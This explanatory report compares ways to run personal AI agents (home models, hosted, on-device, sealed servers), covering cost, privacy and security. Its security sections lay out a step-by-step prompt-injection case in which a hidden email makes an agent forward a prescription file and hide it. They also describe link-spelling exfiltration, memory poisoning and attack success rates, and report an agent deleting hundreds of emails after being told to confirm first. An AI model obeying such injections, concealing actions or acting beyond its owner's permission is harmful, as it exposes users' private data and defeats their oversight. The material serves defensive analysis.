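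This reply makes a reasonable case for access to strong models in negotiations, legal disputes and defence against scams. It does not apply to most of what an agent does with private information, such as managing a calendar, because no one is competing with the user. A user selling a car could also divide the work, as Krikorian's browser design would allow, by keeping medical records with a local model and sending a stronger closed model only the details of the car. That protects the records but not the lowest price the seller would accept, which may be the fact the seller most needs to hide. Kapoor and colleagues suggest instead that people tell their agents to deal only with agents of equal ability. This would work only if there were a trustworthy way to measure an agent's ability and the other side agreed.

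The argument is also weaker for the largest open models, because hardly anyone can run them at home. At 4 bits per weight, Muse Spark Open needs about 400 gigabytes of memory, more than twenty times as much as Glimmer. For most people, "a model they can download and run" means something like Glimmer. Anyone who uses a larger model through a hosting company gives up the privacy that accounts for most of the argument's appeal.

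Large open models can help people who will never run one, because other developers can distill them into smaller models. If Meta stopped making small models, another developer could distill one from Muse Spark Open, as far as its licence allows. This gives supporters an indirect reason to want large models released. However, Meta made Glimmer before it published Muse Spark's weights, so a developer can give people a good local model while keeping its large one closed.

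Kapoor and colleagues also want democratic governments to build public models, partly because access to open ones depends on a few executives and, for Chinese models, on the Chinese Communist Party. An entitlement to an agent does not by itself oblige any particular company to give away its best model. If public models were good enough for personal agents, governments could meet the entitlement themselves. But few such models exist, so for now most people depend on what companies choose to release.

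### Risks to people who do not use the agent

Even if people need to hold their own models, it doesn't follow that developers should publish them whatever the risk. The user gains privacy, but a criminal could use the same model to attack a hospital that never agreed to that risk. Kapoor and colleagues recognise that agent advocates might embolden malicious actors, but still call these agents a Pareto improvement (a change that makes some people better off and nobody worse off), provided that suitable safety rules accompany them. That condition is hard to meet when users can remove a model's safeguards.

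One rule they propose would give agents credentials showing what each agent can do and who is responsible for it. Agents could then refuse to deal with others that lacked credentials. This might reduce fraud in ordinary transactions, but it would not stop hackers, who do not need the target's agreement.

Third parties can also benefit from local agents. A personal agent reads messages that other people wrote, and Muse can store the dietary restrictions of its user's friends, who may never have agreed to let Meta keep information about them. If the agent runs at home, their information stays with the person they gave it to. An assessment of how release affects outsiders should include this benefit, though it is small compared with the harm of a serious cyberattack or an engineered disease.

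A better reply is that most personal agents don't need the models that worry security experts. A model of Glimmer's size adds little risk when criminals can already download Kimi K3.1 Pro, so releasing it hardly sets users' interests against those of outsiders. Their interests do conflict when a model is clearly more capable than anything already public. The extra capability would help personal agents mostly in competitive tasks, but it may put outsiders in much more danger.

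Developers can only partly separate the skills that a personal agent needs from those that help an attacker. A household agent could do without the security training that Z.ai gave GLM-5.3. But Meta trained Glimmer to carry out long plans, use tools, and work out why a tool failed and try again. The persistence that helps an agent rebook a cancelled flight also helps an attacker's agent keep looking for a way into a network.

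## Ways to keep an agent's personal context private

Suppose a woman with epilepsy asks her personal agent to find a cheaper pharmacy and order her next prescription. The agent reads the prescription in her email, searches for prices and fills in an order form. To direct this work, she could run an open model on her own computer or use one that a hosting company runs. She could also use a closed model built into her phone, a closed model on sealed servers whose operator cannot see inside, or an ordinary closed service such as ChatGPT. Her email provider and the pharmacy will see the prescription in every case. The options differ in who else can read it and in the agent's quality and cost.

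### How much memory a home model needs

A computer has to hold a model's weights in memory to run it at a useful speed. Developers usually publish weights at 16 bits, or two bytes, each, so Muse Glimmer's 30 billion weights take up about 60 GB, the figure given in Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026). Meta's launch text in IT-Online gives "over 55GB", probably because Meta counted a gigabyte as 2^30 bytes (about 1.07 billion) instead of one billion. Stored at 4 bits each, the weights would take up about 15 GB.

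The files that people download are slightly larger. Meta publishes a 16.8 GB version for graphics cards with 24 GB of memory and a 19.7 GB version for cards with 32 GB. Both contain only the part of the model that handles text, which has about 28 billion weights, so they use roughly 4.8 and 5.7 bits per weight. The extra bits hold scaling factors, which the computer uses to approximate the original weights, and quantized files often keep the most sensitive weights at higher precision. Across 15 benchmarks, Meta found that the smaller version lost 1.0% of the full model's accuracy on average and the larger one lost 0.2%.

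The model also needs working memory, called the key-value cache, for the text it is handling. Each of the model's layers (the processing stages that text passes through) stores some numbers for every token, so the cache can grow large when an agent reads long email threads. Each of Glimmer's 52 layers stores 1,024 bytes, or one kibibyte (KiB), per token. Raschka's *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes* lists the total as 52 KiB per token, compared with 64 KiB for Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B and 840 KiB for Google's Gemma 4 31B.

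Meta saved more memory by limiting 39 of the layers to the last 2,048 tokens. The other 13 cover the whole context, which can be 131,072 tokens, or nearly 200 pages. Each layer stores 1,024 bytes per token, so at full length the 13 layers need about 1.74 GB and the other 39 about 0.08 GB, for a total of about 1.8 GB.

Two optional parts take up extra space. One lets the model read images. The other, called a drafter, is a small model that proposes up to 16 tokens at a time for the main model to check, which speeds up writing without changing its quality.

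| Part of Muse Glimmer | Version for 24 GB cards | Version for 32 GB cards |
|---|---|---|
| Text model | 16.8 GB | 19.7 GB |
| Image reader | 1.4 GB | 1.4 GB |
| Drafter | 1.6 GB | 1.6 GB |
| Cache at full context | 1.8 GB | 1.8 GB |
| Total | 21.6 GB | 24.5 GB |

APXML's *Muse Glimmer 30B* estimates that the software running the model needs another 2.5 GB. A 24 GB card therefore couldn't quite hold everything at full context, and its owner might have to leave out the drafter or give the agent less to read at once. In Apple's computers, the processor and graphics share one pool of memory, so they don't need a separate card. Willison ran an 18.16 GB version on a Mac and judged that a machine with 32 GB would have plenty of room for other programs.

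With the drafter, Meta measured 233 tokens a second on Nvidia's RTX 5090, a high-end consumer graphics card, and 50 on a MacBook with Apple's M5 Max chip. Glimmer always reasons before it answers, and users can reduce this reasoning but not switch it off. An errand that requires 10,000 tokens of reasoning and writing would take about 43 seconds on the Nvidia card and more than three minutes on the MacBook. That is slow for a conversation but fine for a task that can run overnight, such as ordering a prescription.

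### What it costs to run a larger model at home

Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights, so by the same arithmetic it takes up 1,632 GB at full precision and 408 GB at 4 bits. Apple's *Local and Distributed Large LLM Inference with MLX and RDMA* (2026) lists a 4-bit version at about 493 GB, which is larger because this format also stores more than the weights. The largest Mac Studio, Apple's desktop computer for professionals, has 512 GB of memory. That leaves too little for the computations, so the model needs two Mac Studios, with half of the layers on each.

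Each machine costs at least $22,299 (Miller, 2026, *Apple reveals pricing for Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM*), so the pair costs at least $44,598. Meta's instructions also allow four machines with 256 GB each, which would cost about $43,200 at the prices in TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM*. Kimi K3.1 Pro has more than three times as many weights, so it would probably need four of the 512 GB machines, which would cost about $89,000.

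These prices have gone up. In March 2025 Apple sold a 512 GB Mac Studio with an older chip for $9,499. Memory has since become scarce, and TechRadar considers the rise in Apple's price per gigabyte roughly in line with the market. Apple doesn't disclose what it pays for components, so outsiders can't tell how much of the increase is profit. Households that can't afford the hardware for large models may have to wait for the shortage to end or for smaller models to improve.

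A pair of Mac Studios can run such a large model at a reasonable speed because the model uses only 42 billion of its weights for each token. At 4.8 bits per weight, the machines must read about 25 GB from memory per token. Each machine can read 1.2 terabytes a second, so two that take turns could produce at most about 48 tokens a second. Apple measured just over 36 tokens a second on four machines working together. In Meta's trials on Mac Studios, the model fixed bugs in an iPhone app and edited video without sending anything to a data centre. Apple and Meta were both promoting products, and neither reported how often the model failed.

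For most people, the same money would buy more from a closed service. The $44,598 would pay for 37 years of Meta's more expensive Muse subscription, which is $100 a month. Viticci (2026), in *M5 Ultra Mac Studio Review*, reached a similar conclusion about a cheaper machine with 256 GB. He liked it enough to move his main personal assistants to a Qwen model running on it, but he conceded that its price would cover several years of Anthropic's most expensive subscription, with better results and money left over. His reasons for running models at home included privacy, cost and the fact that it is "cool".

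Fine-tuning a model takes more hardware than running it. Light fine-tuning of Glimmer needs only one data-centre processor, but Hugging Face lists eight as the minimum for full fine-tuning. Apple's software also allows fine-tuning on a Mac, though more slowly. *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), by Meta's PyTorch team, offers tools for retraining Muse Spark Open, but few people could do this outside a data centre. Someone who wants to train a large model on their own letters would therefore have to send them to a rented machine, losing some of the privacy that a home model offers.

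### How well home models work as agents

Meta built Glimmer to run agents, and by Meta's own figures the model is good at choosing tools. The MCP-Atlas benchmark gives a model plain-language requests that don't name the tools needed, and the model has to choose from 220 tools on 36 servers. Terminal-Bench 2.1 tests programming and other command-line work. *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026) gives Meta's scores for the larger models on both benchmarks.

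| Model | Weights | MCP-Atlas | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Artificial Analysis index, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 54.2 | 43.4 | 30 |
| Muse Glimmer | 30 billion | 75.5 | 51.7 | 35 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 62.5 | 60.7 | 38 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | – | – | 52 |
| Muse Spark Open | 816 billion | 89.2 | 76.4 | – |
| Kimi K3 | about 2.8 trillion | under 89.2 | 85 | – |
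| GPT-5.6 Luna (closed) | undisclosed | – | – | 52 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (closed at the time) | 816 billion | – | – | 57 |

Artificial Analysis, which had access to Glimmer before its release, found it weaker at longer office tasks. On a test of realistic professional work, Glimmer scored 953, below the human baseline of 1,000. Qwen3.6-27B and Google's small closed model Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite both scored 1,141. The scores are Elo ratings, as in chess, and on the usual scale a gap of 188 points means that judges would prefer Glimmer's work to Qwen's about one time in four.

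Glimmer did better on simulated customer service for a bank, completing 24% of the tasks, compared with 18% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and 17% for Qwen3.6-27B. That was among the best results for models of its class. When it could not answer a factual question correctly, though, it gave a wrong answer 82% of the time instead of declining to answer, compared with 49% for Qwen3.6-27B. An agent this overconfident has to look things up often, and each search sends some data outside the home.

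A better model small enough for a home computer appeared within a week. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, noted that the new Qwen model matched OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Luna on that index and came within a point of two open models at least 27 times its size. It also came within five points of Muse Spark 1.2, Meta's closed flagship at the time and the basis of Muse Spark Open.

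The October revision of the index, which relies mostly on private or hidden tests, makes that conclusion less secure. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* page now lists a score of 6 for Glimmer, apparently on the revised scale, and a median of 12 for open models of similar size. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, before Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on 28 October. The two versions use different scales, so the change in Glimmer's score does not mean the model got worse. But the gap between home models and the best closed ones looks much wider on the harder tests, and the August scores may have overstated what small models can do.

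The woman with epilepsy can probably rely on a home model to compare pharmacy prices, particularly if she approves the order herself. If she wanted an agent to contest an insurer's refusal to pay for surgery, the best closed models would have a large advantage.

### What a local agent still sends out

When the model runs at home, the harness passes it the prescription within the same computer. When the agent then searches for prices, the search engine receives the name of the medicine and probably the woman's town, and can link these to her name if she is logged in. Each pharmacy website receives her internet address and the name of the medicine. The chosen pharmacy also gets her name, address and prescription, as it would if she had ordered the medicine herself.

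An agent buying medicine for someone may search more than she would herself. If it checks twenty pharmacies, looks up side effects and compares generic versions, it leaves a fuller record of her illness than she would by visiting one familiar website. She can limit this by having the agent download a general price list and compare prices on her own device, or by letting it use only a few chosen websites. Approving every search would give her more control but would make the agent tiresome to use.

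The harness can send data out too. Whether OpenClaw uses a model on the same computer or on a rented server depends mainly on the address the user enters, and the agent looks much the same either way. Mixing local and remote models doesn't necessarily keep the data local either. Viticci sometimes has OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra assign parts of a programming job to local models, and whatever they send back to Astra goes to OpenAI.

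Models also differ in how well they keep personal details private. Meta tested Glimmer on CI Memories, a benchmark in which a model is given many personal details about a user and has to write to other people on the user's behalf. Some of the details are necessary for the task, and others would be inappropriate to share. Glimmer revealed 26.4% of the details it should have withheld, compared with 53.4% for Qwen3.6-27B and 12.1% for Gemma 4 31B. But Gemma also included only 53% of the necessary details, compared with about 65% and 67% for the other two.

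These leaks happen without prompt injection, in which someone plants hidden instructions to provoke them. Running the model at home doesn't prevent them, because the agent itself puts the information in the message. Someone worried about her employer learning of her epilepsy may be safer with a model that runs on a company's server and rarely leaks than with one that runs at home and leaks often. If her concern is the company that runs the server, the model at home is the safer choice.

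### Hosted open models and ordinary closed services

With a hosted open model, the prescription goes to the hosting company. Because an agent resends its files and earlier results at every step, the host receives the same private details many times. The host could store them, its staff might be able to read them, and a court could order it to hand them over.

Hosting is cheap, though. Artificial Analysis found three companies offering Glimmer, at a median price of $0.30 per million tokens read and $1.20 per million written. An agent that read 100 million tokens and wrote 5 million would cost $36 a month. For a similar sum, the woman could use a much larger model less often. If she later switched hosts, she could not take back the data the old host had already stored.

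The data takes the same route in an ordinary closed service, except that the company running the model also developed it. The woman relies on a contract and the law for her privacy. Closed providers generally promise business customers that they won't train models on their data and will delete it after a limited time. Consumers often get weaker terms. European law also lets people ask a company what data it holds about them and, in many cases, have that data deleted.

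A company can change its terms. In August 2025 Anthropic, which had not trained on consumers' conversations by default, announced that it would do so unless they opted out. A court can also force a company to break a promise it means to keep. In May 2025 an American judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright lawsuit brought by The New York Times. OpenAI objected but had to comply until September. The order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise customers, but the users it did cover had no part in the lawsuit and no practical way to prevent their deleted conversations from being kept.

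Hosting companies are subject to the same kinds of orders. But anyone can host an open model under stricter terms, or in a country with better privacy law.

### Closed models built into a device

A model can run on someone's own device without its developer publishing the weights for others to use. In 2025, Apple described such a model with about 3 billion weights stored at 2 bits each, which take up around 0.75 GB and fit on a phone. Google similarly builds small Gemini models into Android phones. A model like this can read a prescription without sending it to anyone, so a person who wants only privacy for simple tasks does not need an open-weight model.

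These models are much less capable than Glimmer, which has ten times as many weights as Apple's. When a task is too hard, the phone may pass it to a server, and then the user's privacy depends on that server. Developers also have a reason to keep their best models off people's devices. Once the weights are on millions of phones, someone may extract and publish them, so putting a frontier model on devices could release it by accident.

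The device's maker keeps control of the model. Apple can replace it with a system update, and the owner cannot move it to another brand of phone. Apple lets app developers train small add-ons called adapters to specialise the model, but each adapter works with only one version, so developers have to train a new one for each version. An owner who distrusts the model can test its answers but cannot inspect it the way researchers can inspect an open model.

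### How sealed servers work

Sealed servers use confidential computing and are meant to combine a large model with some of the privacy of a home computer. Ordinary encryption protects data in transit and in storage, but a processor has to decrypt the data to work on it. At that point, the administrator of a normal server can usually read it in memory. A processor built for confidential computing isolates part of the machine, encrypts that part's memory with a key that never leaves the chip, and blocks even the administrator's software from reading the contents. For AI, the graphics processors that run the model need similar protection.

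This is useful only if the user can tell a sealed machine from an ordinary one presented as sealed. Attestation proves in several steps that a machine is sealed.

1. The chip maker puts a secret key in each processor and issues a certificate for the matching public key. People can use the public key to check the processor's signatures but not to forge them.
2. When the sealed machine starts, the hardware calculates a fingerprint of the software it loads. Changing even one character of the software gives a completely different fingerprint.
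3. The machine creates a pair of encryption keys and keeps the private one inside.
4. The processor signs a statement that contains the fingerprint and the machine's public encryption key.
5. The user's phone checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate, and compares the fingerprint with a public list of approved software.
6. If both are correct, the phone encrypts the request with the machine's public key. Only the sealed machine can decrypt it.

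Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, handles requests too hard for an iPhone. Apple builds the servers with its own chips and leaves out the tools that administrators normally use to log in and inspect them. A server deletes each request after answering it. The phone sends data only to servers whose software fingerprint appears in a public log that Apple can add to but not secretly edit. Apple also publishes the software so outside researchers can check which software each fingerprint identifies.

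Apple also hides who sent each request. The request first goes through another company's relay, which receives the user's internet address but can't read the request. The relay then forwards the request without the address to the sealed server, which can read it. This makes it hard for anyone to direct a particular person's requests to a server they have tampered with.

WhatsApp's Private Processing, which Meta introduced in 2025, uses the same general approach with processors from AMD and Nvidia. It summarises unread messages and suggests replies without letting Meta or WhatsApp read the messages. WhatsApp publishes fingerprints of its software in a log that an outside company keeps, and sends requests through an independent relay.

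Both systems were designed to delete the data from each request, but a personal agent has to keep some of it. For the agent to reorder the woman's medicine every month, a server has to store her prescription between orders and read it while she is asleep. The stored files can be encrypted, but the key must be available to the agent when her phone is switched off. A system could release the key only to a machine that passes attestation. Such a system is harder to secure than a service that deletes everything after a few seconds, because an attacker has months to find a way in. Meta will have to solve this problem for Muse Confidential VM, the sealed version of its agent promised for the end of 2026.

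### Attacks on sealed servers

Researchers have defeated the hardware protections on several kinds of processor, mostly by getting physical access to the machine. In October 2025, a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix described an attack called TEE.fail. Using equipment costing less than $1,000, they observed the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They recovered secret attestation keys from an Intel machine and could use them to make an unprotected machine pass as a protected one. The attack also worked on AMD's processors and undermined the attestation of Nvidia's AI chips. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not meant to withstand such physical attacks.

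That exclusion matters because the operator has physical access to its own servers. An attack that requires entering a data centre is less of a worry for a user who fears hackers on the internet than for one who fears the operator, or a government that can give the operator orders. Operators can respond with cameras, tamper detection and outside observers. Apple photographs the components of its servers before sealing them and has an independent observer watch when staff check them again at the data centre. TEE.fail did not test Apple's chips, so it is weak evidence for or against the security of Private Cloud Compute.

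If requests go to randomly chosen servers, an attacker who has tampered with a few machines sees only a small share of requests and cannot choose whose. This protects an agent less than an occasional user because the agent sends more requests. Suppose an attacker controls 10 of an operator's 10,000 servers. A single request has a 0.1% chance of reaching one of them. If an agent makes 1,000 requests, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. A busy agent might make that many in a week, and each request may contain a large part of its owner's history.

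Other attacks work without breaking the seal. In November 2025, Microsoft researchers showed that someone watching the encrypted traffic between a person and a chatbot can often use the size and timing of the packets carrying the answer to tell whether the conversation is about a particular topic. This could work against any remote model, sealed or not, unless the provider disguises the pattern. A model running at home produces no such traffic, apart from its searches.

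A sealed server is clearly better for privacy than an ordinary one. An administrator could read someone's data on an ordinary server from a desk, but the known physical attacks on a sealed server are deliberate operations that take skill, equipment and access, and might leave traces. A home computer, if well maintained, which many are not, still gives better protection against an operator determined to break in.

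### What attestation cannot show

Attestation identifies the software on a machine, but people still have to decide whether to trust it. A program with an approved fingerprint can have a bug that leaks data, or a feature that sends it somewhere the user would not expect. If the operator does not publish the software, a fingerprint shows only that the program hasn't changed. Even if the operator does publish it, the woman with epilepsy won't read the code, so she depends on researchers having the time and interest to do so. She also has to trust the phone app that checks the fingerprint for her, which usually comes from the same company.

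Attestation also can't show whose interests a closed model serves. The fingerprint can include the model's weights, but that would only prove that every user gets the same model. A company could train a shopping agent to favour shops that pay the company, seal the agent in a server and pass attestation every time. The bias might also be outside the sealed software. If the agent asks the company's own search service for pharmacies, that service can put the ones that pay at the top of the list before the agent sees it. The woman would then pay too much for her prescription, even though nobody had read it.

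Sealed servers don't stop an operator from openly weakening or withdrawing its privacy protections either. A public log only prevents secret changes to the software, because phones reject any version that isn't listed. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering its strongest iCloud encryption to new users in Britain, after the government reportedly ordered it to provide access to encrypted data. An operator could likewise retire a sealed service, leaving users to choose between a less private one and none at all.

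Open weights can fill some of these gaps. A hosting company can run an open model on sealed servers, as the start-up Tinfoil does, and use attestation to show that the weights match the published files. Outside researchers can test those files for bias. This setup does not protect against physical attacks or undiscovered biases, but it gives people who can't afford $44,598 worth of computers a fairly private way to use a large open model.

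### Comparing the five arrangements

The table below compares the arrangements on capability, cost and the four interests that lead people to want an agent of their own (privacy, loyalty, continuity and adaptation). It treats each arrangement separately, though people can combine them.

A model running at home or on the user's device gives the strongest privacy for simple errands, but a sealed server is the most practical private choice for hard tasks.

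| Arrangement | Privacy | Loyalty | Continuity | Adaptability | Capability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open model at home | Strong, apart from searches, tool calls and messages | Anyone can test the model, but it may have hidden biases | The owner can keep it indefinitely | High, though training may need rented machines | Good for errands; near the best open models only with very expensive hardware | A computer with 24–32 GB of suitable memory for Glimmer; about $44,600 for Muse Spark Open |
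| Hosted open model | The host can read the data, unless its servers are sealed | Anyone can test the published weights, but the host controls what it runs | The user can move to another host | High, if the host allows custom versions | Up to the best open models, about three months behind the frontier | About $36 a month for Glimmer in the example above; more for large models |
| Closed model built into a device | Strong while the work stays on the device | Outsiders can test its answers but not examine its weights | The maker can replace it with an update | Low; at most, small add-ons | Lowest | Included in the price of the device |
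| Closed model on sealed servers | Good against staff and hackers, weaker against physical attacks | Attestation cannot show whose interests it serves | The operator can change or close it | Low; whatever settings the operator offers | Potentially as high as any closed model | Included with some phones and apps |
| Ordinary closed service | Depends on the contract, the courts and the provider's honesty | The provider can change the model at any time | The provider can change or close it | Low to moderate; some providers sell fine-tuning | Highest | Free to about $100 a month for Muse |

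## Security of agents that can read and act on everything

Running a model at home keeps private data away from companies, but the agent can still delete that data or send it to a stranger. The agent is useful to the woman with epilepsy because it has access to her inbox and files and can send messages. Those permissions also determine how much she can lose if the agent makes a mistake or someone tricks it, whoever owns the weights.

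### An agent that deleted its owner's email

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research at Meta's superintelligence lab, connected OpenClaw to her email and told it to confirm before acting. It started deleting messages anyway. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her Mac mini "like I was defusing a bomb", she wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2026). OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that it deleted hundreds of emails. Axios later wrote that she had lost files from her Mac, but the earlier accounts describe emails.

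Nobody had attacked Yue. She said the agent lost her instruction during context compaction, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long job fills that space, the harness replaces the earlier text with a shorter version. Yue suspected her main inbox was too big. In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she says she had already deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find, though she may have missed one.

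If Yue is right about the cause, the same thing could happen to an agent built on any model, open or closed. Her rule was only text for the model to read. If she had let OpenClaw read her email but not delete it, losing the rule would have done no harm.

Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) warn that agents with access to email and documents may also leak sensitive information without an attacker, as Glimmer did in Meta's privacy test. Their paper, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, is a joint study by the Korean and Singaporean AI safety institutes.

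### How an email can take over an agent

In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads, and the agent follows them against its user's wishes. Suppose the woman's agent has access to her inbox and a file called prescription.pdf.

1. She asks the agent to summarise the day's email.
2. One message, apparently from a pharmacy, contains a sentence asking any AI assistant to forward prescription.pdf to the sender. The sentence is in white text on a white background, so she wouldn't notice it.
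3. The harness gives the model her request and the text of the messages together.
4. The model mistakes the sentence for an instruction and asks the email tool to forward the file.
5. The harness sends the file.
6. The model finishes the summary without mentioning what it sent.

Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that models can't reliably distinguish instructions by their source, because they receive everything as one sequence of tokens. He coined the term "prompt injection" for attacks that exploit this, after a similar attack on databases.

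The last step makes the attack hard to discover. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) tested four models and found that an attack tends to stay hidden when the agent returns to the user's task afterwards. Attackers can write the injected text to make the agent return to the task. The agent's log would still show the forwarded file, but few people read those logs.

Willison's rule is that an agent becomes dangerous when it combines private data, content that an attacker could have written, and a way to send data out. If any one is missing, the attacker can't steal the data. A personal agent usually has all three. An inbox alone supplies the first two, since it is private and anyone can write to it.

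Willison considers a way to send data out the easiest of the three to remove, but finding every route can be hard. Claude's browsing tool, for example, could open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that appeared on a page it had already opened. Ayush Paul built a website with a separate link for each letter and told Claude to spell out who its user was by following the links one at a time. From the links Claude followed, Paul learned the user's name, home city and employer. Willison reports in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that Anthropic has since closed the gap by stopping the tool from following links on the pages it opens.

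The rule covers data theft but not other kinds of damage. An injected instruction to delete an inbox or order a hundred boxes of the wrong medicine can work without the agent reading private data or sending it anywhere.

### How often the attacks work

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest that the security company Gray Swan ran to test agents' resistance to prompt injection. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, without knowing which model was which. They tried to make agents do harmful things, such as marking an urgent contract email as read. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final answer also hid what had happened. About 3% of attempts succeeded, including some against every model. The participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action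 to aim for, so a real attacker would find it harder.

Dziemian and colleagues then tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. The Claude models resisted best, followed by Grok 4 and the GPT models, while open-weight models were generally weaker. But Amazon's closed Nova 1 Premier did almost as badly as the worst open model. A model's general ability predicted its resistance only weakly, and its developer's training methods seemed to matter more.

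Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) describes tests from July on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers try to make an agent steal data or transfer money without permission. An automated attacker was tested on 949 pairs, each combining an innocent task with a malicious one, and it rewrote its text after each failure. The models had no outside defences. Against Muse Spark 1.1, the attacker succeeded on the first attempt for 0.7% of pairs and within five attempts for 2.5%.

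The smaller models that people can run at home did much worse on AgentDojo. Attacks succeeded 28.4% of the time against Muse Glimmer, according to a copy of Meta's model card posted by Unsloth, which makes tools for running open models. The card doesn't give the number of attempts, so this result isn't directly comparable with the one for Muse Spark 1.1. If the attacker had five attempts, as in the Muse Spark 1.1 test, the success rate against Glimmer was about eleven times as high.

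| Test | Attack | Open-weight models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues, contest | People; every attempt counted | Kimi K2 4.8% | Claude Opus 4.5 0.5%; Gemini 2.5 Pro 8.5% |
| Dziemian and colleagues, second test | Attacks that had already beaten some model | Kimi K2 30%; Qwen3 VL 53% | Claude Opus 4.5 2.5%; Nova 1 Premier 51% |
| Meta, AgentDojo | Automated; first attempt | – | Claude Opus 4.8 0.5%; Muse Spark 1.1 0.7%; GPT-5.5 1.2% |
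| Unsloth, AgentDojo | Automated; attempts not stated | Gemma 4 31B 25.6%; Muse Glimmer 28.4%; Qwen3.6-27B 40.3% | – |
| *IterInject* | Automated; rewritten after failures | GLM-5.1 35%; DeepSeek-V4-Flash 96% | – |
| *Security Engineering of OpenClaw* | Injection into OpenClaw | DeepSeek-R1 31%; Llama 4 Maverick 35% | GPT-5.2 37% |
| *INFUSE* | Injection during 40 everyday tasks | – | Claude Haiku 4.5 8.4%; Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 41.9% |

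These percentages depend heavily on the test, and a closed model can look almost immune in one and fail badly in another. *Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (2026) ran three models in the same harness and found the closed model slightly more vulnerable than the two open ones. Meta also tried to make programming agents leak a secret key by hiding instructions in documentation they read. The first attempt succeeded 1.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8, 24% against Muse Spark 1.1, 52% against GPT-5.5 and 92% against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

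An agent can also resist an attack and still fail its user. In *INFUSE* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely obeyed injected instructions, but it completed only 53% of its tasks when they were present, compared with 75% when they were not.

An agent's memory can let one successful attack affect later sessions. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) tested attacks that plant false information in OpenClaw's long-term memory and exploit it in a later session. Once the information was in the memory file, the later exploit worked 91% of the time on average across four closed models. Remembering years of someone's life makes an agent more useful, but the agent may also keep relying on false information it read in a single email.

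### What attackers gain from published weights

Attackers rarely succeed on the first try, so practice helps them. *IterInject* (2026) measured this on four open-weight models, with 248 cases each. The original attack texts worked in 19 of the 992 cases (2%). After a program repeatedly rewrote the texts in response to the models' behaviour, attacks worked in 635 cases (64%). Successful attacks took three attempts on average.

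An attacker who has downloaded a model can test many malicious emails on it without any provider noticing, then send the victim one that worked. The weights also let the attacker calculate which changes to the text would make the model more likely to obey, instead of guessing. The attack may still fail if the victim's harness or instructions differ from those the attacker used in testing.

Attackers seem to gain little against the best closed models by practising on a weak open one. In tests by Dziemian and colleagues, none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5, although they worked 25–64% of the time on more vulnerable models. Attacks that had beaten Opus worked 44–81% of the time on the other models. Published weights therefore mainly endanger people who run the same model or a similarly weak one.

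### Patching and watching agents at home

In the same AgentDojo tests, 11.9% of first attack attempts succeeded against Meta's first Muse Spark, compared with 0.7% against version 1.1. Meta replaced the old version on its own servers about three months after launching it. If people had downloaded the model, Meta could not have replaced their copies. Some would have kept the old version because it worked well with their other software or because their computers couldn't hold the new one.

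Many weaknesses are in the harness rather than the weights, including the gap Paul found. Anthropic could close it for everyone who used Claude's own browsing tool. People who connect Claude to OpenClaw have to update OpenClaw themselves, just as they would with a local model. In Willison's experience, companies usually fix such gaps in their own products quickly but can't protect people who assemble an agent from different tools.

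A home agent may also run with nobody watching it. MK describes people who connect OpenClaw or Hermes to their email, calendar and files and largely leave it to work alone, such as a freelancer whose agent monitors clients' messages overnight. Anthropic automatically scans the web pages and files its coding agent reads and warns the model about suspected injections. The freelancer could install a similar filter, but would have to keep it up to date and would see attacks on only one inbox. A provider that sees the same malicious email reach a thousand customers can protect the rest.

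A central service, by contrast, can expose all its users through one mistake. According to Last Week in AI (2026), a badly configured database at the chatbot app Chat & Ask AI exposed 300 million messages from 25 million people. To get the same information from home agents, an attacker would have to break into each home's computer separately. This separation protects less against prompt injection, because an attacker can send the same email to thousands of people who run the same model.

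Owners of home agents can also inspect and restrict them. The woman could remove the tool that sends files, or let the agent visit only three pharmacies' websites. An open harness gives her most of this control even with a closed model. With downloaded weights, she can also disconnect the computer from the internet while the agent sorts her medical records, which she couldn't do with a model on someone else's server.

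### Limits outside the model

No model resists every injection, so developers also use ordinary software to limit what an agent can do. The simplest method is to restrict the agent's permissions. An agent with read-only access to an inbox can't delete anything, however persuasive a malicious email is. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, introduced in June 2026, restricts the network requests through which ChatGPT could leak data. Willison approves because the restriction doesn't depend on an AI model's judgement, but he infers that ChatGPT's normal settings don't reliably stop a determined attacker. OpenAI's head of security acknowledges that the mode makes ChatGPT less useful and recommends it only for people at higher risk.

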